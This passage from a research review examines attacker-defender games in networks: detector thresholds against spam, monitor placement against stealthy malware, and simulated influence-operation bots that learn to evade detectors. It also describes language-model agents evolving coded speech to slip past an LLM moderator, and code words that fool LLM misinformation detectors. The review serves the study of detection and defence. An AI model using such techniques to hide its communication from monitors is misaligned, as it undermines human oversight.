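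The attacker starts with an ideal malicious message x and looks for the altered version z and starting node s that give the greatest reach. The distance between the feature lists of x and z can't exceed a budget ε, and z must pass the detector at every node in the network. If no z within the budget passes at every node, the attacker sends x.

The defender wants benign messages to spread and malicious ones to stop, and chooses Θ to maximise

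α Σ σ(i, Θ, x) − (1 − α) Σ σ(s, Θ, z(x))

The first sum covers every benign message from every possible starting node. The second covers every malicious message, in its altered form, from the node the attacker chose. The weight α sets the balance between the two sums, but a value of 0.5 doesn't weight the two goals equally, because in a network of 64 nodes each benign message counts 64 times, once for each starting node, and each malicious message counts once.

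This is a Stackelberg game with the defender as leader. As in Brückner and Scheffer's model, the defender's problem is bilevel because the attacker's problem is nested inside it. This bilevel problem is made harder by the lack of a simple formula for the expected reach.

### Turning two problems into one

Yu and colleagues first assume that the defender knows where the attacker will start. They can then arrange the network as a tree, with the starting node at the root, its neighbours in the first layer, their neighbours in the second, and so on. They replace the expected reach with the sum of w·z over the edges of the tree, usually with less weight on later layers. This makes the attacker's goal linear in the message's features, and so far easier to optimise.

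The verdicts are still hard to optimize against, because a detector's decision jumps from pass to block at the threshold. Yu and colleagues replace the jump with a smooth quantity, the distance in log odds between the message's score and the threshold. This makes the attacker's problem convex, so a search can't get stuck at a local optimum that isn't the best overall.

The best solution to a convex problem is one that satisfies a list of equations and inequalities called the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions. Suppose the attacker has one feature z and gains 2 for each unit of it, the detectors allow z up to 0.5, and the budget allows 0.8. The best choice is 0.5. There, the detectors' limit pushes back with a force of 2, which balances the gain, and the budget exerts no force because it isn't used up. The KKT conditions express this balance for any number of features and limits. Adding them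 to the defender's problem as constraints replaces the attacker's inner problem, which leaves a single problem to solve.

The defender can now improve the thresholds by gradient descent, which means repeatedly moving each one a little in the direction that helps most. This requires knowing how the attacker's best message will shift in response. In the example, lowering the detectors' limit from 0.5 to 0.45 lowers z by the same amount, and a small change in the budget does nothing. With many features and thresholds there is no formula for z, but the KKT conditions still tie it to Θ. Let f be the list of conditions, written so that each equals zero, and let v hold the altered message and all the balancing forces. The implicit function theorem then gives

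∂v/∂Θ = −(∂f/∂v)⁻¹ (∂f/∂Θ)

The defender uses these rates to adjust the thresholds, resets any threshold below 0 to 0 and any above 1 to 1, solves for the new attack, and repeats.

The last stage no longer assumes that the defender knows the starting node. The algorithm computes one set of thresholds for each node where the attack might start. It then finds the attacker's best starting node and message against each set, and keeps the set that leaves the defender best off. With 64 nodes, this means solving 4,096 attack problems for every malicious training message. The procedure is not guaranteed to find the best defence, because it considers only defences designed for one starting node and may miss a compromise that does fairly well against all starting nodes.

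### Testing it on spam

Yu and colleagues tested the method on a public collection of 4,601 emails with 57 features each. They used 3,681 emails to train a logistic regression, a standard classifier that turns a weighted sum of features into a score between 0 and 1. They set the thresholds on another 460 emails and tested them on the last 460. Every node used the same logistic regression, and only the thresholds differed.

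The networks were artificial and had 64 nodes. Some had a few hubs with many connections, and others were small-world networks, in which people's contacts tend to know each other but short paths connect most of the network. The method had three rivals:

- one threshold of 0.5 at every node;
- a classifier retrained on altered spam until it stopped changing, again with 0.5 everywhere;
- the ordinary classifier with the threshold adjusted at a single node, chosen by simulating the spread of unaltered mail.

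The new method gave the defender the best result at every attack budget except the smallest, 0.001, at which the attacker could alter almost nothing. Its advantage was largest in the networks with hubs and at the largest budget, 0.01. The single adjusted threshold usually came second and often beat retraining, even though retraining, unlike the single threshold, accounts for altered messages. Yu and colleagues conclude that taking the shape of the network into account is crucial.

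The rule that a message must pass every detector weakens that conclusion. All the nodes gave a message the same score, so to pass every detector it had to score below the lowest threshold in the network. Suppose 63 nodes use a threshold of 0.5 and one poorly connected node uses 0.05. If the attacker can lower a message's score from 0.9 to only 0.45, the message would pass every node except the strict one. The attacker in the model then gives up and sends the original, which every node blocks, whereas a real spammer would ignore the strict node. A defender in the model can therefore gain a lot by setting one very strict threshold where little legitimate mail passes. Yu and colleagues do not report how far their results depend on this. The rival with one adjusted threshold would have benefited too, if that threshold came out below 0.5.

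Because the nodes share a classifier, a message that gets past the strictest threshold on its route also gets past all the others, so the extra checks add nothing. The general model allows different classifiers at different nodes, which would be a better test of whether repeated checks help.

The experimenters invented the link between content and spread by drawing each edge's weights at random between 0 and 1. A higher value of any feature therefore made a message travel faster, whether the feature was an interesting piece of news or a telltale word from an advertisement. This creates a conflict between evasion and reach, but the strength of that conflict comes from random numbers rather than from how people share things. Under the Rayleigh distribution, a message also becomes more likely to cross an edge in the next moment the longer it has waited there, whereas people usually become less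 likely to share a post as it gets older.

The alterations were small. Yu and colleagues scaled every feature to run from 0 to 1 and measured the attacker's budget as a squared distance. With the largest budget, the attacker could move one feature by a tenth of its range, or all 57 by about 1.3% each. Rewriting a message with a language model could change far more.

Finally, the experiment gave both sides full information. The attacker saw the network, the classifier and every threshold, which is a severe test of a defence because most spammers know less. But the defender also knew exactly how each feature affects spread along each edge. A platform would have to estimate those weights from past cascades, and the experiment doesn't show how well the thresholds work when the estimates are wrong.

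### Where to put a few monitors

A company can't afford to have a specialist examine every computer for unknown malware, so it must choose which ones to watch. Haghtalab, Laszka and colleagues study this choice in *Monitoring stealthy diffusion* (2017) for attacks on one particular target. Their example is Stuxnet, a worm that spread through USB drives and local networks towards uranium-enrichment equipment in Iran and had to stay hidden until it got there. By contrast, the Code Red worm of 2001 revealed its presence at once by defacing the websites on the servers it infected.

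In the model, malware starts at one node and spreads across each edge with a given probability. The defender wins if the malware infects a monitored node before it reaches the target. If both happen at the same moment, the attacker wins. Spreading more widely gives the malware more routes to the target but also more chances of hitting a monitor.

If the starting node is random, extra monitors have diminishing returns, because a new one helps only in outbreaks that the existing ones would have caught too late or not at all. Suppose monitor A catches 60 of 100 simulated outbreaks. Monitor B catches 55, but A also catches 50 of those. Monitor C catches only 30, but A catches just 5 of those. A and B together catch 65, while A and C catch 85. The defender should therefore pair A with C, even though B catches more outbreaks than C on its own.

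A greedy method chooses monitors one at a time, each time adding the one that catches the most outbreaks that those already chosen would miss. Haghtalab and colleagues prove that this achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible detection probability, apart from a small simulation error. Guaranteeing a noticeably higher share is NP-hard. The guarantee still holds if monitors take time to recognise an infection.

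An attacker who sees the monitors before picking the starting node is much harder to stop. No efficient method can guarantee even a tiny fraction of the best result possible with the same number of monitors, unless many problems that experts believe to be hard turn out to be easy. *Detection Games*, a set of lecture slides by Vorobeychik, explains that the defender can get a guarantee by using more monitors, choosing a good set for each possible starting node and combining the sets. With ten possible starting nodes, getting within 10% of what the best three monitors could achieve takes about 70 monitors.

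An attacker who needs secrecy can go from certain success to certain failure by releasing malware at more nodes. In one example, malware released at one node is five steps from the target and six from the monitor, so it reaches the target undetected. If the attacker also releases it at a second node, four steps from the target and three from the monitor, the monitor detects it before it reaches the target.

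Haghtalab and colleagues ran simulations on random networks of 100 nodes and on a map of the internet with 68,526 nodes, each a group of connected networks under one administrator. In each case, they picked ten possible starting nodes and ten possible monitors at random. When the starting node was random, the greedy method's choice of monitors came very close to the best possible, and on the internet map, adding monitors beyond the fourth made little difference. When the attacker chose the starting node, simple rules without guarantees did better than the method with a guarantee. The researchers acknowledge that the map does not show the routes malware takes.

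Placing monitors well can't make up for a weak detector. The model assumes that an infected monitor always raises the alarm eventually. But if all the monitors run the same software and the attacker has tuned the malware to evade it, none of them will raise the alarm, wherever they are.

An attacker may want to reach many nodes rather than a single target. For this case, *Towards Robust Monitoring of Stealthy Diffusion* (2018) counts the defence as successful if the outbreak stays below one size threshold or a monitor detects it before it reaches a second. It also lets the attacker change how likely the outbreak is to pass along each edge, because an attacker can influence how people usually interact.

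### Blocking nodes and edges

A defender can also close off parts of the network before an attack begins, for example by disconnecting some computers. *Blocking Adversarial Influence in Social Networks* (Jia, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) models this as another Stackelberg game. The defender blocks a limited number of nodes, and the attacker then picks the starting nodes that spread the message to the most remaining nodes. The model has no detector, so rewording the message doesn't help the attacker.

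Even computing the reach of a given set of starting nodes is difficult, so Jia and colleagues count only those nodes and their immediate neighbours. They also let the attacker choose fractions of nodes, which makes the attacker's problem linear. They can then build it into the defender's problem, much as Yu and colleagues did with the KKT conditions. Allowing fractions changed the attacker's best score by less than 0.3% in their tests on two real networks. The method extends to blocking edges, with one cost for every edge and another for every node, but the experiments block only nodes.

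One of the networks came from the social website Hamsterster and had 1,858 users and 12,534 friendships. The defender blocked 400 users, and the attacker then started a simulated cascade from 30. When the defender blocked the 400 users with the most friends, the cascade reached about 189 people. When the algorithm chose 400 from among the 639 best-connected users, it reached 133, or about 30% fewer. The algorithm took about ten minutes, compared with seven seconds for the simpler method. On artificial networks with a few large hubs, simple rules such as blocking the best-connected nodes did about as well as the algorithm.

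Blocking 400 users cuts off more than a fifth of the site, but the model includes no loss to those users. *Removing Malicious Nodes from Networks* (Yu and Vorobeychik, 2018) includes that loss. The defender uses estimates of how likely each account is to be malicious to decide which accounts to remove. The defender's loss increases with each benign account removed, each link cut between a removed benign account and a remaining one, and each link that still connects a malicious account to a benign one. An account with a 30% chance of being malicious may be worth removing if it has hundreds of contacts who would be exposed, or worth keeping if those contacts rely on it, whereas a single threshold for all accounts would treat both cases the same.

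They tested this on samples of 500 people from a real Facebook network, using tweets that people had labelled as hate speech or not. With equal weights on the three kinds of loss, their method had a total loss of 39.6, compared with 72.3 for a single threshold. When the loss from removing benign accounts had the most weight, their method reduced the total from 60.8 to 5.9. But when links from malicious accounts had 70% of the weight, the single threshold did better, with a loss of 44.3 against 56.2. This weighting is the closest to a fast-spreading attack, where stopping contact with malicious accounts matters most.

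The researchers used real Facebook connections and real tweets, but assigned the tweets to people at random. Real hateful accounts may cluster together, and their owners may change what they write once a platform starts removing accounts. The loss also counts only direct links, so it leaves out anything a contact passes on. A follow-up paper, *Distributionally Robust Removal of Malicious Nodes from Networks* (Yu and Vorobeychik, 2019), makes the method less sensitive to errors in the estimated probabilities.

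Few tests of these network games use real data, and most of those that do combine real connections with simulated spread. *The Effect of Network Topology on the Equilibria of Influence-Opinion Games* (Bayiz, Amini and colleagues, 2025) is a more recent example. It uses a Facebook network of 4,038 people, but its defender answers harmful messages with opposing ones instead of detecting them. The people's opinions are also artificial. The researchers used an algorithm that draws networks by placing connected people near each other, and treated each person's position in the drawing as an opinion. None of these experiments follows recorded cascades while an attacker rewrites messages to get past detectors at different nodes, so the evidence for the advantage that Yu, Vorobeychik and Alfeld found for separate thresholds still comes from simulated spread in networks of 64 nodes.

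## Does hiding from the detector cost the attacker reach?

The network experiment by Yu, Vorobeychik and Alfeld set at random how much a disguise slowed a message down. There are two views of what to expect with real content. The first is that evasion and reach conflict. Detectors learn from past attacks, and those attacks used whatever made people react, so an attacker who removes the telltale features also removes some of the appeal. Facebook's claim that engagement rises as posts approach the limit of what is allowed fits this view, since toning a post down would then reduce engagement. Le, Tran-Thanh and Lee (2022), in *Socialbots on Fire*, likewise expect a trade-off between a bot's influence and its ability to avoid detection.

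According to the other view, a skilled attacker can evade detection without losing reach, because readers and detectors respond to different things. If a detector relies on how often an account posts, the attacker can post less often without making each post less interesting. Tian and Rizoiu cite a psychological theory in which two goals conflict when they compete for the same means. The disagreement is therefore about how much the features that attract readers overlap with the features that reveal an attacker.

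### Simulated operators with two goals

Tian and Rizoiu built simulated accounts, which they call agents, from the posting histories of real influence operations. Before each post, an agent chooses one of 28 emotion labels, then decides whether to write something new or retweet, and then how long to wait, from ten seconds to a day. A separate, fixed language model writes the text, so the agents can change how they behave but can't search for wording that fools the detector.

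Each agent begins with one of three policies, or rules for choosing the next action:

- The cloned policy imitates the accounts in Twitter's archive of state-backed operations.
- The engagement-trained policy is a clone that has learned to prefer actions that a prediction model expects to draw more comments, shares and emoji reactions.
- The evasion-trained policy is a clone that has practised against a fixed detector, which the researchers did not use in any later test.

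The agent then plays against a detector. After each post, the detector can flag the agent, clear it or wait. An agent with the evasion goal receives 1 if the detector clears it and −1 if the detector flags it. An agent with the engagement goal is rewarded after every post based on the predicted reactions. The joint goal gives equal weight to the evasion result and the average engagement per post. Averaging prevents an agent from scoring higher on engagement just by lasting longer.

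Nine games pair each of three policies with each of three goals, and in these the agent and the detector train in turn. In a tenth, the clone never adapts and only the detector learns. In each round of the nine, the agent plays a batch of episodes against a frozen detector and improves its policy. It then stays fixed while the detector trains on those episodes and on the histories of genuine accounts with similar topics and activity. The agent's input includes whether the detector is still monitoring, but never the detector's scores. Players that train only against the latest opponent tend to lose the ability to beat older strategies, so the researchers sometimes brought back an earlier version.

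The data came from 20 campaigns that Twitter disclosed between October 2018 and February 2021. The researchers used 12 for training and kept eight for later tests.

### Gains and losses in the nine games

Tian and Rizoiu compared the agents by testing them all against one fixed detector trained only on the archived campaigns. The table shows how each agent differs from the clone that never adapted. Survival is the estimated chance that an account reaches the end of an episode without being flagged, with differences given in percentage points. Engagement is the predicted number of reactions per post. The engagement figures are approximate, and those for the joint goal are the results for evasion plus the reported changes.

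| Goal | Cloned start | Engagement-trained start | Evasion-trained start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | survival +17, engagement +3 | survival +25, engagement +19 | survival +32, engagement +3 |
| Both | survival +5, engagement +8 | survival +13, engagement +40 | survival +29, engagement +14 |
| Engagement | survival −11, engagement +6 | survival +2, engagement +45 | survival −5, engagement +5 |

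Adding engagement to the evasion goal reduced survival by 12 points for two of the starting policies but by only 3 for the evasion-trained one. The goals therefore conflicted, but how much depended on the agent's earlier training. The agent that was first trained on engagement and then given only the evasion goal gained 25 points of survival and kept 19 extra reactions per post.

The agents' behaviour explains much of the conflict. The engagement-trained agent that kept pursuing engagement retweeted about once a minute, choosing posts with an emotional intensity of 0.7 to 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. The clone waited about ten minutes and stayed between 0.3 and 0.5. Twitter had caught the archived campaigns retweeting in the same rapid, emotional way, so the detector had learned to flag it. As agents trained for engagement alone, the frozen detector's performance rose from 0.73 to 0.92. The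 evasion-trained agent that pursued evasion waited longer, retweeted less and came to resemble genuine users. The detector needed an average of 9.1 steps to decide about it, compared with 3.2 for the clone.

The table's result for the agent that retweeted every minute fits this explanation badly. That agent should have been the easiest to catch, yet its survival rose by 2 points. Tian and Rizoiu do not reconcile the two results, but they warn that their survival estimate is rough because it drops an account from the count once the detector clears it. Another of their tests supports the idea that engagement training makes accounts easier to detect. They trained new agents for 100 rounds to evade the archive-trained detector directly. Agents with the engagement-trained start ended up evading it 52% of the time, compared with 78% for the cloned start and 81% for the evasion-trained start.

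Other entries in the table suggest that the conflict is weaker than it looks. Agents that pursued both goals earned more predicted engagement than agents that pursued engagement alone, both from the cloned start (8 against 6) and from the evasion-trained start (14 against 5). The engagement-only agents had clearly not found the most engaging behaviour available to them, possibly because a flagged account stops posting and so has less experience to learn from. The table shows only what this training procedure found, and a better attacker might lose less engagement.

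The comparison between the three starts was also uneven, because the researchers penalised agents with the cloned start for straying from the archived behaviour but did not penalise the other two. When they removed the penalty, the cloned agents evaded detection 5 to 8 points more often, which would close much of the gap with the engagement-trained start. They also behaved much less like the real operations.

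### From reactions per post to reach

An account's total audience depends on both its survival rate and its reactions per post, because an account that survives longer publishes more. The product of the two is a rough measure of reach. Suppose the clone survives 20% of the time and gets 30 reactions per post. The engagement-trained agent that pursues only evasion then survives 45% of the time with 49 reactions, for a product of 22. If it pursues both goals, it survives 33% of the time with 70 reactions, for a product of 23. But if the clone already gets 100 reactions per post, the same gains give products of 54 for evasion alone and 46 for both goals. Giving up 12 points of survival for more reactions can therefore increase reach for an obscure account but reduce it for a popular one.

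These are also predicted reactions, and nobody read the posts. Two of the three goals reward an agent for raising the prediction, so an agent with either goal may have found actions for which the model predicts too many reactions. The agent that gained 45 reactions per post is the most likely to have done this, since it optimised the prediction both before and during the game. The model also predicts only the responses to individual posts and doesn't cover what happens as people share them.

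The archive is also biased, because it contains only operations that Twitter caught. It ends in 2021, and the researchers kept only campaigns at least 60% in English. Accounts that combined wide reach with good concealment, if any existed, would be the most likely to be missing. A detector trained on the rest would learn to associate engaging behaviour with getting caught, which would make the conflict between reach and concealment look stronger than it is.

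One archived operation does seem to have lost reach by staying hidden. Accounts that Twitter attributed to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, mostly wrote original posts, and only 14% of their tweets were retweets. At a threshold that flagged 10% of genuine accounts, the archive-trained detector missed 58% of the GRU accounts. Their most-liked English tweet, a report from Syria, got 157 likes. But a single operation can't show whether the accounts attracted so little attention because they were discreet or because their posts were dull.

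### What the defender gains

Tian and Rizoiu also used the agents to train a better detector. They ranked the ten agents by how often they got past the detectors from all ten games. They then trained a new detector against the easiest agent and added harder ones as the detector improved. The new detector missed 15% of adaptive agents, compared with 43% for the detector trained only on the archives, and its false-alarm rate was 10% instead of 12%. It took slightly longer to flag an account, 5.1 steps instead of 4.8.

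The order in which the new detector trained against simulated agents affected how well it identified campaigns by state actors that were absent from the training data. Its F1 on these campaigns was 0.81, compared with 0.74 when the same agents came in random order, 0.67 when the hardest came first, and 0.62 when it trained on archived campaigns alone. An existing detector called IOHunter, which also examines links between accounts, scored 0.79 without any adaptive training. The gap between 0.81 and 0.79 is within the variation between runs. So on unfamiliar campaigns, training against simulated agents mainly helped a detector that reads one account's history match one that can compare accounts.

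The new detector had a larger advantage over IOHunter against adaptive agents, but it had trained on those same agents, so the attack by new agents is a fairer test. After 100 rounds of learning to evade the new detector, the new agents got past it 18–23% of the time, depending on their starting policy, compared with 52–81% for those attacking the archive-trained detector. An operator who trained agents for more than 100 rounds might do better. A 10% false-alarm rate is far too high for automatic suspensions, though a platform could use the flags to choose accounts for closer inspection.

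### Bots that build a following

An earlier experiment separated the two aims. Le and colleagues controlled each simulated bot with two cooperating agents. One chose its next activity (a tweet, retweet, reply or mention) so as to avoid detection, and the other chose which user to win over as a follower. Both worked towards a score of

influence × (1 + time before detection),

so a bot that neglected either aim did badly. Influence was the number of people that news could reach through the bot's followers. In the simulation, each person who received the news had one chance to pass it to each of their own followers, with a fixed probability.

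The bots faced a detector trained on nearly 15,000 labelled Twitter accounts, half of them bots. It used ten measures of activity, such as the number of tweets and the ratio of retweets to replies, and had an F1 of nearly 0.9 on accounts outside its training data. During the bots' training, it checked each one after every 20 actions. The researchers then tested the bots on 90 real networks showing how news articles had spread on Twitter. The bots' strategy increased influence by up to 18% and the ability to stay undetected by up to 40% compared with simpler strategies.

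The rival strategies pursued the most influential users immediately. These users followed a little-known bot only after repeated contact, which made the bot easier to detect. The trained bot collected ordinary followers first and approached influential users once it had a reputation. With only 50 followers, it had less influence than its rivals, but it overtook them later because it survived. Concealment therefore reduced reach at first but increased it over a longer period, so an experiment that stopped early would have shown only the reduction.

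The set-up favoured the bots in several ways. The detector was never retrained, and it did not use what a bot wrote or whom the bot contacted. News was also equally likely to spread however the bot behaved, so evasion could not make the news less interesting. *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) places such bots in a line of research that now includes simulated campaigns in which groups of language-model accounts coordinate posts and comments.

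### Misspelled hashtags on Instagram

In 2012, Instagram banned several hashtags that promoted eating disorders, and users responded by respelling them. Georgia Tech's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn’t Help* (2016) describes a study by Stevie Chancellor and colleagues, which found that posts with the altered tags discussed self-harm, isolation and thoughts of suicide more often than posts in the wider community of people with eating disorders. The researchers suggested leaving such tags searchable and showing links to help to anyone who selected one.

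In *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia*, Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues (2017) analysed 2.4 million posts from January 2011 to November 2014 to measure how people responded to the respelled tags. Of these posts, 51% contained an altered tag and none of the originals. They defined a spelling's depth as the smallest number of character insertions, deletions or replacements needed to produce it from the original, so #anarexia has a depth of one and #anarexyia a depth of two. Deeper spellings became more common over time, and posts that used them received more likes, after accounting for users' popularity and the number of hashtags on each post. Altered spellings did not grow rapidly on Twitter in the same period, which supports the view that Instagram's ban caused the change.

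Stewart and colleagues found that users in their first ten weeks drove the shift to more heavily altered spellings, though they tended to abandon altered spellings over time. If the spellings had worked as a code that shut outsiders out, long-standing members should have used the most altered ones while newcomers caught up. Newcomers who adopted more heavily altered spellings also stayed active for longer, so any effort the spellings required did not keep them away.

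The extra likes are weaker evidence that evasion had no effect on appeal. A hashtag mainly helps people find a post, and misspelling it leaves the picture and caption as clear as before. Instagram may also have hidden or removed more posts with obvious tags. If so, posts with deeper spellings would have collected more likes because more people could see them. That would still help someone trying to evade moderation, but readers might have liked the posts just as much with the original spelling. Some of the most common deep variants were versions of a secret-society tag that anyone can read, and they may have attracted likes because they signaled membership.

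Newer codes involve more than spelling. *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos* (2026) describes videos that use images of deer to romanticise frailty, alongside altered words and coded sounds. An outsider may see only a deer, so view counts for such content overstate how many people the harmful message reaches. A study of reach therefore needs to measure how many viewers understood the message.

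### Code words and comprehension

Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026), in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, build comprehension into the attacker's aim. Algospeak is language that people alter so that other people can understand it and automatic moderation can't. If U is the share of readers who understand a message and D is the probability that the detector flags it, the attacker chooses the amount of alteration that maximises

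U × (1 − D).

More alteration usually lowers both U and D.

To estimate the two curves, the researchers wrote 20 sentences of COVID-19 misinformation and altered up to about half of each one, starting with the words that mattered most for detection. They used seven methods, including code words, abbreviations, pictures and several kinds of respelling, which produced 700 messages. They then used seven language models both as detectors, judging whether each message was misinformation, and as readers, trying to recover the original words.

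Code words were the most effective disguise and the hardest to read. With GPT-4o-mini, half of the messages escaped detection at about 2.7 code words per sentence, but with just one, the model correctly recovered the meaning only 40% of the time. In all seven models, recovery fell below half at about one code word per sentence or fewer, while half of the messages escaped only at 1.7 or more. Most readers therefore could not understand a message with enough code words to be likely to escape. The models could usually read simple misspellings, but they still flagged them.

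Some alterations between these extremes worked better for the attacker. When the researchers respelled words to form different real words, four of the seven models began missing most of the misinformation while they could still recover most of the words. In the fitted curves for GPT-4o-mini, one code word gets about 7% of messages past the detector with 40% recovery, so U × (1 − D) is about 0.03. Five respelled words get about 75% past with 46% recovery, which gives about 0.35. The second figure is rough because the recovery curve fitted only moderately well, but the wide gap suggests that the loss of readers depends more on the kind of disguise than on the amount.

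The readers in this experiment were language models, and they could not have learned the substitutions beforehand because the researchers had invented them. Real communities teach their codes to members, and Fillies and colleagues expect such shared knowledge to let people understand more heavily altered text. That would help an attacker whose audience already knows the code. The scoring was also strict, because a model had to recover almost the exact original words, while a person may grasp the point of a sentence without them.

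### Codes that evolve under a moderator

In *Simulation of Language Evolution under Regulated Social Media Platforms* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), language-model agents develop their own indirect speech. Two agents talk privately while a third moderates their conversation with a keyword filter and a language model. In one scenario, each agent must convey a four-digit password without mentioning numbers. In the other, a buyer and a seller arrange an illegal pet sale without discussing it openly.

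Each agent keeps separate lists of strategies for evading the moderator and for making itself understood. After a violation, it works out what gave it away and adds new evasion strategies. After a completed conversation, the partners compare what each understood and revise their strategies for being understood. The agents favour strategies that have worked before but also try neglected ones, and they sometimes combine two into a new one. The earlier *Language Evolution for Evading Social Media Regulation via LLM-based Multi-agent Simulation* (2024) did not use this gradual selection, and its agents replaced their whole set of strategies at once. The new method worked better in the long run, with a clear advantage after about 35 rounds.

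Over 50 rounds, the agents held longer conversations before the moderator interrupted them, and they conveyed more of the information correctly. The gain in accuracy is partly a result of the scoring, which counts an interrupted conversation as conveying nothing. Accuracy therefore rises whenever more conversations reach the end, even if the agents become no clearer. Evasion was also far from complete. With a limit of five turns per conversation, the best model managed 136 of a possible 250 turns in the pet trade and 84 in the password game.

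Cai and colleagues then showed successful conversations to 40 people, who generally understood them. In one conversation, the speakers called a parrot a "tropical chatterbird" and Japanese yen "Rising Sun coins". The readers knew the speakers were trying to get past a moderator, which would have prompted them to look for hidden meanings. Someone scrolling through a public feed would not have that warning. Some readers also found the pet-trade conversations forced and conspicuous, so a disguise that got past the automatic moderator could still look suspicious to people.

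The simulation measures whether one willing partner understands, and its agents can check with each other after a conversation ends. The author of a public post can't do that with thousands of strangers. To reach them, the author has to use hints that anyone can follow or wait for the code to become widely known, and both also help the platform learn it. The simulated moderator kept the same rules throughout, so the experiment doesn't test whether the audience or the platform would learn a new code first.

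## Can the pattern of spread expose an attacker, and can it be faked?

The agents in that simulation changed only their words. To spread a message widely, an attacker also needs accounts to post and share it, and each account leaves a record of when it acted, what it shared and whom it followed. A language model can reword a post in seconds, but nobody can give a new account three years of believable history that fast. An operator who needs fifty accounts to push one story on the same morning also can't hide the coordination by spreading their posts over a year.

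Defenders can't always get these records. Schneider, Yuan and Rizoiu (2026), in *Beyond Content*, point out that newer platforms such as TikTok and Reddit often have no explicit follower network, and that platforms increasingly restrict access to such data. Outside researchers then have to work from public posts, comments and their timestamps.

### Scoring a cascade

A propagation-based detector classifies a post by how it spreads. It builds a tree with the post at the root and a node for each share, linked to the node where the sharer got the post. It attaches data to each node, such as the delay before the share and the sharer's past posts. It then reduces the tree to a short list of numbers. A simple detector measures depth, breadth and speed, while a more elaborate one learns a summary by combining data along the branches. A classifier trained on the trees of labelled posts turns the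 summary into a score.

Two posts can each have 100 shares but spread differently. In one, 95 of the shares came directly from the original post within five minutes, while the other spread over two days through six levels of forwarding. If most fake stories in the training data spread like the first post, a detector that looks only at the pattern of spread will score it as more likely to be fake, regardless of their content. After only five shares, though, the two patterns might have looked the same.

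In *Attacking Fake News Detectors via Manipulating News Social Engagement*, Wang, Dou and colleagues (2023) consider detectors that use the pattern of spread impractical to attack. They reason that an attacker would have to get many users to share the post, and that simple checks for unusual activity would catch the attempt. They did not test this. An operator who already runs thousands of accounts would not need to recruit users, but would still have to make the accounts share at believable times.

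### Finding accounts that act together

To build a coordination graph, an analyst chooses an action that unconnected people seldom repeat together, such as sharing the same link within a minute of each other, and lists each account's actions of that kind. The analyst then computes how similar each pair of accounts is and draws an edge between them if the similarity is unlikely to be a coincidence. An account's score can be the total weight of its edges, so accounts in a dense cluster score highest.

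Suppose 1,000 links circulate in a week and two accounts each post 20 of them. If both chose at random, they would have 0.4 links in common on average (20 × 20/1,000). If they have 12 in common, they are probably not choosing independently. One measure of similarity divides the number of links in common by the number of different links either account posted, which gives 12/28, or 0.43. Links to a big news story should count for less, because thousands of unconnected people post them on the same day.

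Schneider and colleagues describe how Giglietto and colleagues used this approach to find Facebook accounts that repeatedly shared the same links within narrow time windows. Pacheco and colleagues extended the approach to other shared actions. TrollMagnifier, a related system for Reddit, starts from known trolls (accounts that people run to manipulate discussion) and looks for other accounts that behave like them. It reached an F1 of 0.978.

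Members of a fan club or a protest movement can also post the same link within minutes of each other, so a dense cluster of accounts doing this is evidence of coordination but not of deception. An operator can avoid forming a cluster by staggering posts or giving each account different links, but the campaign then loses some of the early burst of attention that made coordination worthwhile.

### Learning from neighbours

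A graph neural network scores a post or an account partly by its connections. Each node starts with a list of numbers describing it, such as a summary of a user's past posts. The network then updates every node by combining its numbers with an aggregate of its neighbours' numbers, often an average. A second round brings in the neighbours' neighbours. A classifier turns the node's final numbers into a score. Training on labelled nodes sets the weights of the whole model.

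With one number per node and equal weights, a single round is

new value = ½ × own value + ½ × average of the neighbours' values.

Suppose a fake story has a value of 0.8 from its text, and the four users who have shared it average 0.8 because they often share fake stories. Its new value, the average of the two, is also 0.8, so a detector with a threshold of 0.7 flags it. If the attacker rewrites the story to lower its text value to 0.65, the new value only falls to 0.725, because the sharers' average is still 0.8. The detector still flags the story, while a filter that used only the text and the same threshold would miss it.

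### Operators on Reddit

Schneider and colleagues ran the most direct test of behaviour against text. They ignored the links between accounts and asked whether an operator's own habits are enough to expose them. They modelled each Reddit user's behavioural policy, a table of how often the user takes each of six actions in each of 12 situations. The actions include starting a thread, commenting on a thread's first post, replying to another comment, and waiting for a reply. A situation is the latest event, such as receiving a reply that disagrees. If a user received 40 such replies and started a new thread after 10 of them, the table's entry for that situation and action is 0.25.

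A classifier then learned to separate trolls from ordinary users by the 72 numbers in each table. The researchers also tried training a model to imitate each user until a second model couldn't distinguish the imitation from the real history. They then used the imitating model's policy in place of the table.

The study's data covered 12,064 Reddit users and more than 38 million activity steps from 2015 to 2018. The trolls were accounts that Reddit had linked to Russia's Internet Research Agency. Reddit named 944, but 797 had no activity left to collect and another 48 had fewer than ten recorded interactions, so the study used the remaining 99. Each of its 25 runs compared them with 99 ordinary users who had histories of similar length.

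The imitation method reached a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 for trolls and the F1 for ordinary users) of 94.9%, compared with 93.9% for the simple table of frequencies and 91.2% for a text classifier. Most trolls rarely replied. In one group of 50, starting threads typically made up 85% of the policy, compared with about 5% for ordinary users. Trolls were also twice as likely to post again within a minute, though the policy tables do not record waiting times directly.

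An accuracy of about 95% on a balanced test can still mean many false alarms when ordinary users far outnumber trolls. If the classifier wrongly flagged 5% of the 11,965 ordinary users in the collection, it would flag about 600 of them while catching 94 trolls. Reddit also identified the trolls using its own methods. If those methods relied partly on behaviour, the study may overstate how well behaviour exposes operators whom Reddit missed.

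Three of the 99 accounts consistently passed as ordinary users, and all three mostly replied to other people. Nothing in their posts clearly marked them as state-sponsored, so Reddit may have mislabelled them, or their operators may have kept them as cover. In either case, another operator could pass by mostly replying, though this would probably reduce reach because a reply deep in a discussion is less immediately visible than a new thread.

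Schneider and colleagues also replaced 40% of each user's actions with random ones, and the table of frequencies still scored 90.9%. This tests how the method handles messy data, but an operator would choose replacements that look ordinary. Tian and Rizoiu's simulated accounts, described in the previous section, learned to do roughly this. Schneider and colleagues then simulated a troll taking over a genuine account. When the first 10% of the history was genuine, the policy method scored 90.1% and the text classifier 88.1%. When half was genuine, the policy method fell to 86.1% and had no advantage over the text classifier.

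### Borrowing respectable neighbours

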